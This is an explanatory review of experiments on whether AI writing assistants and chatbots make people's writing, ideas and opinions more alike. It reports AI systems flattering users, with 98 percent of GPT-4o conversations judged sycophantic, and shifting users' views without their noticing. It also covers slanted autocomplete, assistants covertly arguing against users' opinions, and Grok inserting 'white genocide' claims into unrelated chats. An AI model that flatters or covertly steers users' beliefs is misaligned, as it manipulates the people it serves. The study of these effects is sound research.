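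In 63 percent of 4,503 cases, participants preferred the AI version to the paragraph they had already written themselves. They edited the AI version in only 23 percent of cases, and most of those edits were minor. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs, without knowing that AI had written some of them, and judged the writers on 29 attributes. On 100-point scales, AI made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 9.6 points more optimistic, and their paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. It also made the writers seem better educated and richer. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' impressions matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less closely for the AI versions.

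Writers also came across as more alike when they used AI. Readers' judgments varied significantly less for AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5, because AI made hesitant writers seem about 18 points more confident and already confident writers less than 3 points more confident. The measurement may exaggerate this difference, since confident writers had less room to rise on the scale, and a paragraph that scored low partly by chance would tend to score higher on any second attempt.

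The increase in apparent extremity seems to conflict with the neutral essays that Abdulhai and colleagues found. This may be because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's opinion, which it then argued for more forcefully than the writer had (k above 1 in the notation used earlier for mirroring). People who ask a chatbot for an essay on a general question may give it no opinion, and so get its balanced default. If this is right, the same assistant could make opponents on a political issue sound further apart while making undecided people sound alike. The two studies also differed in their subjects, countries and methods of judging, so this explanation needs a direct test.

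Giving the model more of the writer's own text reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. Across the attributes measured on 100-point scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only an agreement rating, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. The three companies' models nearly always changed impressions in the same direction, so switching between them would not have helped much.

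In a follow-up with 669 writers, warning them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. The stakes were low, however, and people may take more care with a text that will appear under their own name.

In another follow-up relevant to preference tuning, Röttger and colleagues generated several AI paragraphs for each writer and used reward models, trained on the readers' judgments, to pick the one that would best preserve the apparent strength of the writer's opinion. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers also preferred the AI version less often, in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. The selected paragraphs made writers seem less confident and less clear, and readers' impressions of those qualities were closely correlated with their impressions of extremity.

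The researchers think the distortions most likely arise because developers train models to produce text that raters favour. This is a conjecture, since they didn't compare models before and after tuning, but the writers' choices show how it could happen. On average, writers rated the acceptability of seeming clearer at 81 out of 100 and of seeming more politically extreme at only 35. A choice between two paragraphs doesn't record those separate judgments. A model trained on choices like these could learn to exaggerate people's opinions, because the exaggerated paragraphs also tend to sound clearer and more confident.

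## Experiments on stories and ideas

People who get ideas from an AI model tend to write stories that readers like better, but their stories also become more alike. The average effect is small, and it depends heavily on which parts of the work people leave to the model.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for an idea did.

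Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had received help. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness than stories by people writing alone. Usefulness here meant suiting the intended readers and having the potential to become a published book. Writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while the most creative gained little. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to ask for ideas even though the stories as a whole become more alike.

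To measure that narrowing, Doshi and Hauser took the cosine between each story's embedding and the average embedding of all the other stories in its group, then multiplied it by 100. Compared with the group without AI, this score was 0.87 points higher when writers had one AI idea available and 0.72 points higher when they had five. The paper also gives these increases as 10.7 and 8.9 percent. Those percentages are shares of the 8.1-point gap between the highest and lowest scores in the group without AI, so they don't mean the stories were about 10 percent more alike.

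That gap depends on two extreme stories, so the standard deviation would be a better basis for comparison. If the scores followed a bell curve, 95 stories would typically span about five standard deviations, which would make one standard deviation about 1.6 points. The increases would then be about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations, which are roughly medium effects.

Comparing each story with an average also makes the change look smaller than comparing pairs of stories would. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each story, so a story resembles the average more closely than it resembles any other single story. If pairs of stories typically have a cosine of 0.81, a story's cosine with the average of many others is about 0.90, the square root of 0.81. A rise from 0.900 to 0.909 on Doshi and Hauser's measure would then correspond to a rise from 0.810 to about 0.826 between pairs.

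The design also made convergence more likely. Every request for an idea on a given topic sent GPT-4 the same one-sentence prompt, which the writers couldn't change, so all the variety in the ideas had to come from the model. But the design also made convergence less likely, because writers couldn't paste the ideas into their stories, which many people would do outside a laboratory.

### The average across experiments

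De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of creative work. Their conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of d = 0.334. At this effect size, if someone picked one piece made with AI and one made without it, the AI piece would be the more typical of its own group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference. That difference would be hard to notice in a handful of stories, but it could matter across millions.

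*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes how de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments into idea generation, writing, visual art and open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. They found that AI's effect on uniformity was strongest for idea generation, where people propose solutions to a defined problem such as poor public transport. They found no strong evidence that the effect differed among the other three.

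An extreme example comes from an experiment by Lee and Chung in which people used ChatGPT for tasks such as inventing toys and gifts. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, reports that a later reanalysis found only 6 percent of the toy ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 percent of those produced without it. An idea counted as unique if it didn't overlap in meaning with any other idea in the set, a standard that becomes harder to meet as the set grows. Among 100 ideas, a 2.8 percent chance of overlap between any two would leave only about 6 percent unique. The contrast between the two groups is still striking, but the 6 percent doesn't mean that nearly everyone had the same idea.

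An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger effect. Across six experiments from four studies, AI reduced the diversity of ideas by an average of 0.86 standard deviations. The results varied widely, and differences beyond chance accounted for about 94 percent of the variation. Removing one outlier lowered the estimated reduction to 0.66. De Rooij and Biskjaer's average is a better guide because it draws on far more evidence, but an average over such varied experiments is of little use for predicting the effect of a particular tool on a particular task.

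Researchers may also be more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Holzner and colleagues had too few experiments to test for this publication bias. De Rooij and Biskjaer tested for it and concluded that it doesn't explain their result. But with only 19 studies, such tests can easily miss moderate bias, so the true average effect could be somewhat lower.

All these estimates compare a group with access to AI with a group without it. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out what happens when only a share x of people use an assistant. They define diversity as the average difference between two works drawn at random, which gives

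diversity = (1 − x)² × D(unassisted) + x² × D(assisted) + 2x(1 − x) × D(mixed)

where the three D terms are the average differences between two unassisted works, between two assisted works, and between one of each. Suppose two unassisted works differ by 0.6 on average, two assisted works by 0.3, and a mixed pair by 0.6. If everyone uses the assistant, diversity falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If half do, it falls only to 0.525, a quarter of the full loss, because only a quarter of pairs consist of two assisted works. Moderate adoption could therefore do little damage, with most of the loss coming as the last people take up the same assistant.

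Nguyen and colleagues also collected stories and scientific hypotheses from people working with a Qwen model. Diversity generally fell as adoption rose, and it fell fastest when users copied the model's answer.

### Who supplies the ideas

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories developed in six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, a different person handled each stage, and for others, GPT-4 Turbo handled all six. Readers rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.35 for the human stories. But the human stories were far more varied, with an embedding-based diversity score of 0.53 compared with 0.19 for the AI stories.

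Most people who write with AI fall between those extremes. Li and colleagues also ran the model at a fairly low temperature, 0.5, which may have widened the gap.

They then gave one kind of task in an otherwise automated chain to people:

| Task done by people | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

When people wrote the plans, the stories kept much of their variety even though the model wrote and revised everything that followed. People who wrote a draft from the model's plan added less variety, and the model's revisions then removed some of it. Human reviews made almost no difference, apparently because the model rarely acted on them. Human revisions added the most variety, but those stories had the lowest average creativity rating, 4.54. With only about two dozen chains in each arrangement,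 the differences in creativity among the four were not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues also used another AI model to classify revisions by people and GPT-4 Turbo. They found that people more often removed parts of the plot or changed their role, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded and elaborated on what was already there. A model that revises this way will keep the idea it is given, whether that is an unusual one from a person or a common one from another model.

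A preregistered experiment on metaphors in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) fits this explanation. Writers who received ideas from AI produced the most uniform set of metaphors. The metaphors stayed varied when people supplied the ideas and AI only polished the wording. Polishing can still change how readers see the writers, as it did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

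Saving time may conflict with preserving variety. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people who wrote a draft for the model to finish spent about as long as people working alone. Those who edited the model's draft finished faster, but the ideas came from the model.

### Rewards for originality

Participants in most of these experiments had little reason to stand out. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave some participants an incentive to be original. They had 200 people write a short story and another 400 write a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. Separately, half could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality.

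Texts written with AI were still significantly more similar to one another than texts written without it in 19 of 28 comparisons based on embeddings. However, people changed the model's text a great deal. Its first full drafts were on average 43 percent more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, so experiments that study a model's raw output will overstate the convergence among its users.

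The originality bonus made the AI-assisted camera pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly changed in the same direction, but by too little to rule out chance. Even with the bonus, people using AI wrote less varied work than people writing alone.

Participants who could earn the originality bonus still used the model but kept less of its text. In their typical camera pitch, 67 percent of three-word phrases came from the model, compared with 87 percent for participants who could earn the quality bonus. An AI judge rated the originality group's pitches slightly lower on technical quality. Lower quality doesn't fully explain the extra variety, because that group's pitches were still more varied when compared with pitches that had the same quality score.

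Competition may also have contributed to the result, because only the most original entries could win the originality bonus, while everyone who met a set standard earned the quality bonus. If so, convergence should be weaker in contests such as university admissions than in routine work, where a text only has to be good enough.

Jo and Raghavan found that people who had used AI more kept more of the model's text, and their writing was more alike. These users may have had other aims, such as finishing with less effort, but the finding gives little reason to expect that practice alone will restore variety.

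### One assistant or two

The writing experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* tested whether a second assistant helps. Its 247 participants each wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one. Some had no AI, some had either Claude or ChatGPT as a general assistant, and others had both, with each model in a different role. On the creative essay, for example, one model commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure. The assistants offered short comments as people wrote.

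The average similarity between the essays' key points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and two was not (p = 0.065), so the experiment only suggests that a second assistant preserves variety.

Even if the benefit is real, it might come from the assigned roles, not from using two companies' models. Some of the people with one assistant used Claude and others used ChatGPT, but their ideas still became more alike as a group. People with two assistants were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused. Nguyen and colleagues also report that a mixture of models and personas can preserve variety, especially when people can work through ideas with the assistant instead of receiving a finished answer.

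### After people stop using AI

If AI changes how people think rather than only supplying ideas, some of the similarity in their work should remain when they work alone again. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a seven-day laboratory experiment with 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks while others worked alone. ChatGPT improved its users' work over five days. When they worked without it on day 7 and again on day 30, the improvement disappeared, but their work remained more alike.

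This is weak evidence for a lasting change. The students produced 3,302 ideas, but ideas from the same person are not independent, and 61 people is a small sample. Former users might also have remembered and reused some of ChatGPT's suggestions, which would make their answers similar without changing how they think about new problems.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of persistence across several studies that tested people again after they had used AI, but they call this evidence preliminary because there were few such studies. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), which also tested people without assistance after they had used a model, concludes that AI help might hinder their independent creative performance. People can do worse in different ways, so a fall in performance doesn't by itself show convergence.

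### What a comparison with no AI leaves open

Dolan, de Rooij and Biskjaer analyzed only experiments that compared people using AI with people working alone. Their average therefore can't separate the convergence caused by preference tuning from that caused by other training or by many people consulting the same source. In their essay experiment, Padmakumar and He gave people both a base model and a tuned one, which researchers have rarely done.

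A group working alone is also a poor control because its members see no suggestions at all. Psychologists have found that people who see an example tend to produce ideas close to it, an effect called "fixation", and de Rooij and Biskjaer liken their results to it. Giving a third group suggestions written by many different people would help separate the effect of a model's suggestions from the effect of seeing any suggestions.

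Convergence can occur without a language model. *AI and jobs* describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI tools to analyse their games. Feedback from the tools improved their play but also led them towards similar opening moves. Preference tuning can't explain this, because chess programs search for winning moves rather than answers that people prefer.

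## Experiments on what people believe after using AI

Essays that people write with AI are poor evidence of what they believe, so researchers have also asked people their opinions after they used it. Several experiments show that a deliberately slanted assistant moves its users' opinions towards the slant. Far fewer have measured whether users also come to agree more with one another, and their results conflict.

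### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others received suggestions from a GPT-3 model, which the researchers had instructed to argue the positive side for half of them and the critical side for the other half. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19).

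Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some of them with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that people who got these suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. A third group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less, so learning new arguments can't explain the whole effect. Writing itself may contribute, because people sometimes infer what they think from what they have just written.

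Dolan also reports that the shift appeared among the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted none of the suggested words. But Williams-Ceci says attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean that the average for the whole group shifted when they were counted.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some participants received slanted suggestions from GPT-4 as they wrote. Their opinions again moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not change. Telling users about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those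 who received suggestions considered them "reasonable and balanced".

Warnings have worked in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT changed people's minds less after researchers told them it was politically biased. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a similar benefit when people classified tissue samples with a faulty AI adviser. Autocomplete may be harder to guard against because people see each suggestion while they are busy writing a sentence. Williams-Ceci suggests testing warnings that appear alongside the suggestions.

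The abstract of the 2026 paper describes users' attitudes as having "converged towards the AI's position", but such a shift doesn't necessarily make attitudes more alike. The survey by Jakesch and colleagues allows a rough check. Scoring "good for society" as 1, "not good" as −1 and an undecided answer as 0 gives a standard deviation of about 0.82 among people who wrote alone. The reported effect size implies about 0.81 among users of the positive assistant. More of these users took the side the assistant favoured, but they were almost as divided as the people who wrote alone. However, a question with only three answers would miss people who moved closer together without changing their answer.

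### What a deliberate slant shows about ordinary assistants

Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to learn how much influence a model could have. When someone argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions began to follow that person's opinion, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the person's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86 percent of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. An assistant without them would more often help people argue for what they already think.

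The experiments show that writing suggestions can change attitudes and that few people notice. The effect sizes don't apply to ordinary assistants, which may take no consistent position on a topic or may change position when the user disagrees. The experiments also provide little evidence about preference tuning, because the slant came from the researchers' instructions.

Strongly slanted AI responses do sometimes reach the public. Kalla and two co-authors cite Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Scientific American reports that Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete papers, considers deliberate bias in such tools very plausible.

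A model can also move people's opinions without being assigned a position. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. A control group recorded their views without a model. The analysis included 616 people, who rated their opinion from 0 to 10 before and after.

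| Position assigned to GPT-4o | Average change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |
| Not far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| Too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |

The model with no assigned position moved people's opinions towards its default view about two-fifths as far as the model explicitly instructed to hold that view. An AI judge classified 98 percent of the conversations without an assigned position as sycophantic, so a model can flatter people and still move them towards its default view.

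People who disagreed with that default moved furthest, which should bring opinions closer together. In the control group, people who began one point apart finished, on average, 1.02 points apart. The average gap was 0.90 after a conversation with no assigned position and 0.77 after one in which GPT-4o argued that feminism had not gone far enough. But individuals varied around these averages, so the overall spread could have stayed the same or grown if the conversations also sent people with the same starting opinion in different directions. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, convergence on one topic with one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

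### Disagreement after one conversation

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, measured the spread of opinion directly. They compared conversations with AI to deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in the United States between 2019 and 2023. About half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest were about taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

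The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 groups of policy proposals and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models discussing policy had only one instruction, not to reveal their name or maker. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average.

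The average opinion on each proposal tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. This relationship was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but did not appear among people who had talked about travel. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots.

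Disagreement did not follow the same pattern. The polls had brought people closer together, while the conversations with AI did not:

| Change, in points on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, political proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation, proposals about chatbots | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

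The rise in the standard deviation after the conversations was statistically significant by itself (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). Some of the rise might therefore have occurred without the conversations, for instance because people answered the same questions twice. The rise was also small, at less than 4 percent if the standard deviation began at about 3 points, which is plausible on such a scale. The change in the partisan gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71).

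This is reasonable evidence that a short conversation with AI didn't reduce disagreement, and weak evidence that the conversation increased it. The comparison with deliberation is also weaker than it looks in the table, because the polls were held in earlier years with different people and took far longer than ten minutes.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why opinions did not converge, but they didn't test this. The wording of the task may also explain it. Participants could start with a ready-made message that asked the chatbot to help them "explore my own views", which invites people to develop their own position. Someone who had answered 5 for lack of an opinion might then have settled on 3 or 7, and many such changes would widen the spread. In a deliberative poll, by contrast, people hear their opponents' reasons from the opponents themselves.

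The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment. If one model had made its users' opinions more alike, users of the others would probably have moved towards similar opinions.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a much broader experiment and found convergence. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market or deciding how far to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning before they chose. For each task, they were randomly assigned either to consult an AI model before choosing or to decide alone.

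AI advice moved the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though the model gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. When the researchers told the model to be more sycophantic, the convergence weakened, but the two groups still ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 percent had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

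Part of the convergence was probably people correcting mistakes, which is desirable. In tasks with a right answer, AI advice improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more when the model's responses contained more facts. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between these tasks and those that depend on taste or values, so error correction may not be the whole explanation.

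The two experiments conflict less than they seem, because they measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the averages of two groups, which can move closer without reducing the overall spread if choices within each group become more varied. The nearest measure in *DeliberationBench* is the partisan gap, but party poorly predicts opinions on hydrogen fuel or how a chatbot should behave. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks also posed a narrow problem on which a few facts could help, whereas participants in *DeliberationBench* discussed policy in open-ended conversations. A study that reported both measures for the same participants would help show how much each difference matters.

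AI can also prepare people to talk to each other. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared groups that discussed policy after reflecting on it with an AI guide, after reflecting on it with static material, or without either. During the discussion, the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56, 0.45 and 0.37 points respectively. Each decrease was statistically significant, but the differences between them may not have been. Overall, opinions moved about as far with the AI guide as without it. If the guide added to the convergence, it apparently did so by making people more open to one another, without pulling them towards a particular position.

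### A shared but temporary shift in values

A model might influence users' priorities without changing their opinions on particular issues. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 Americans three real dilemmas from Reddit. One was about a man deciding whether to take a better job in another city although his partner preferred to stay. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then completed a questionnaire on their values. They handled the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before advising on the second, three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and a fourth group read a fixed AI-written text about it.

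The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. All three groups that used a model still moved towards "personal focus", which covers values such as achievement and independence, and away from "social focus", which covers tradition and concern for others. Compared with the control group, which read the fixed text, the shift was d = 0.51 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for values such as personal success, while concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group had almost disappeared.

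People moved in the same direction but did not measurably converge. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants came to rank their values more alike or that their advice became more similar, even though the model gave different people very similar replies. The average embedding similarity between different people's conversations was 0.88 to 0.90 for the replies, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the messages people typed. Some of that gap arises because longer texts on the same subject tend to score higher. Each person's advice did share more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

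This result is less reassuring because everyone in the control group who faced a given dilemma read the same AI text. If that text made their advice more alike, the conversations could have had the same effect without producing a difference between the groups. A control group without AI on the second dilemma would have been a better test of homogenization.

By the third dilemma, the AI groups did show less spread than the control group on one measure, the participants' value profiles. Rahman and colleagues divided this spread into differences in direction and differences in magnitude. If one person rates achievement two points above tradition and another rates it half a point above, their profiles have the same direction, because they rank the values in the same order, but different magnitudes. The table shows how the spread changed from the first dilemma in the three AI groups combined,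 compared with the control group.

| Spread between people | Second dilemma, after AI | Third dilemma, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whole profile | −0.127 (p = 0.267) | −0.346 (p < 0.001) |
| Direction only | +0.143 (p = 0.037) | −0.038 (p = 0.601) |
| Magnitude only | −0.075 (p = 0.446) | −0.255 (p = 0.004) |

People became more alike in how sharply they distinguished between values, but not in which values they ranked highest. Just after the conversations, their rankings were if anything slightly more varied. About half of the later contraction came from a rise of 0.145 in the control group's spread, while the spread in the AI groups fell by a median of 0.150. The contraction became clear only after the shift in the average had faded, which is hard to explain if the models had drawn people towards a common set of values. It could be a real delayed effect, but it needs to be replicated before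 anyone treats it as homogenization.

### From ten minutes to years of use

Most of these experiments measured people within minutes of a single session. Over years of use, the effects could accumulate, level off or disappear, depending largely on how quickly each one fades. The shift in values had almost disappeared by the next task, but other effects last longer. In a side experiment, Kalla and two co-authors paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Participants' attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60 percent of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later.

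If someone had such a conversation every three weeks, and each one added 0.168 standard deviations to the 60 percent of the earlier shift that remained, the total shift would level off at about 0.42 standard deviations. If nothing faded, it would approach 3 standard deviations within a year. Both figures assume the tenth conversation has as much effect as the first, which is unlikely, but they show why one can learn little about long-term use from a single measurement.

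The main experiment in the same study comes closest to a long trial. For eight weeks, 3,160 registered voters used a custom-built assistant with web search and the other features of a commercial chatbot. For some of them, the assistant quietly argued against their existing opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. These arguments should have brought supporters and opponents closer together. Opponents moved by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022, so the gap between them narrowed by about 0.08. At the end of the study, a single openly persuasive conversation narrowed the gap in a different group by about 0.64.

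The covert arguments had little effect mainly because people rarely saw them. After five weeks, only a third of users had seen any mention of basic income, and the researchers needed to add economic news and suggested topics to the assistant to raise this to 60 percent. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of the effect over time. But users averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned the policy, so the experiment is a weak test of frequent repetition. Preference tuning also affects habits that appear in almost every reply, such as reassuring users or giving balanced answers, and users would encounter these far more often than an argument about one policy.

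In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who already used AI at least weekly converged more than the others (p = 0.02). People may learn to make better use of AI advice with experience. But participants' prior AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so the difference might equally reflect who becomes a frequent user.

A trial of long-term homogenization could reuse much of the design of the basic-income study, which gave people four weeks to get used to the assistant, paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week and retained 81 percent of them through the final survey. But the trial would need different comparisons, because everyone in the basic-income study used an assistant, so that study can't show what using AI does to people. If the trial compared the same model before and after preference tuning, the two versions would have to be about equally useful, or people would abandon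 the worse one.

Another design would separate the effect of shared defaults from the effect of AI influence in general. Everyone in one group would use an assistant with the same default answers to contested questions. In a second group, each person's assistant would have its own consistent set of defaults, drawn at random from a wide range. The assistants would be equally opinionated in both groups. If people's opinions became more alike only in the first group, or much more alike there than in the second, the shared defaults would be the likely cause.

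Such a trial would have to be large, because changes in spread are harder to detect than changes in an average. If opinions follow a bell curve, detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in the average with the usual 80 percent power takes about 400 people in each of two groups. Detecting a 10 percent fall in the standard deviation takes about 700 per group, and a 5 percent fall about 3,000. Recording opinions beforehand reduces these numbers. Rahman and colleagues had 50 people per group and acknowledged that they could detect a moderate shift in the average but might miss a change in spread.

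People also influence each other, which experiments on separate individuals can't measure. Someone without an assistant still reads colleagues' AI-assisted messages and talks to friends who use AI, so the control group would show some of the effect too. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole schools or workplaces to a single condition, but they would need many of them. Keeping the model unchanged throughout the study would make the results easier to interpret, but after a few years they would apply to an assistant that hardly anyone still used.

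## Changes in published text and online debate since ChatGPT

The experiments described so far lasted minutes or weeks. Researchers can look for slower changes by comparing what people published before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These comparisons cover far more writers than any experiment, but the writers chose whether to use AI, and researchers usually have to guess which texts it helped to write.

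In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran about 490,000 English-language web pages from 2021 to 2026 through a detector, a model trained to tell AI writing from human writing. In July 2026, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged about 9 percent of pages on commercial (.com) sites and about 1 percent on university (.edu) and government (.gov) sites.

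The detector flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from before ChatGPT, and people presumably wrote nearly all of the flagged ones. If that error rate hasn't changed, roughly a tenth of the .com pages it flags today are false alarms.

### Less variation in style

Pages don't necessarily become more alike because AI wrote a large share of their text. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested whether writing has converged. Their study, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, uses more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Only three of the datasets follow writing over time: 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. All three begin in January 2018. The Patch articles end in November 2023, and the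 other two datasets end in November 2024.

The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as the share of its words that are distinct and the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of each score across texts and averaged the five variances. A fall in this average means that texts became more alike in complexity, but not necessarily in their plots, findings or opinions.

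Variation declined in all three sources after ChatGPT's release, but the pattern differed:

| Source | Before the release | At the release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Falling |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling slightly |
| Computer science abstracts | Already falling | No clear change | Falling nearly three times as fast |

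Patch's sharp drop is weak evidence of AI's influence, although it is the only sudden change. People adopted ChatGPT gradually, so a change in the site's contributors or editing could explain an immediate drop at least as well as AI could.

To link the declines to AI, Sourati and colleagues estimated the share of each month's texts that AI had written. Their detector, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text's wording is, because language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. In benchmark tests, it detects more than 95 percent of AI texts and wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of human ones. Its accuracy on texts that people and AI wrote together is unknown, so the monthly estimates may miss many texts written with AI help.

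They then ran a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another. Estimated AI use helped predict later variation in the abstracts (using the previous five months, p = 0.036) and the Reddit stories (using the previous 20, p = 0.002), but not in Patch. The Reddit result is fragile despite its low p-value. With 20 months of history for each series, the model has to estimate 41 coefficients from only 62 usable months, and ChatGPT was available for just 24 of them. Much of the apparent link could come from the earlier months, when most of the texts the detector flagged were probably false alarms.

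Even a robust link could have other causes, because the study has no comparison group of similar writers without access to AI. The abstracts were already converging before ChatGPT. New contributors, different forum rules or a fashion for a certain kind of paper could also reduce variation. The average scores rose over the same period, and some measures have an upper limit, since no text can have more than 100 percent distinct words. A general move towards richer vocabulary could therefore shrink the differences between texts, just as survey answers bunch together near the end of a scale.

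### What happens when a model rewrites a text

In separate tests, Sourati and colleagues avoided most of these doubts by comparing the same texts before and after rewriting. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro revise them with neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". They report that the variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, equivalent to a fall of 11 to 29 percent in the standard deviation.

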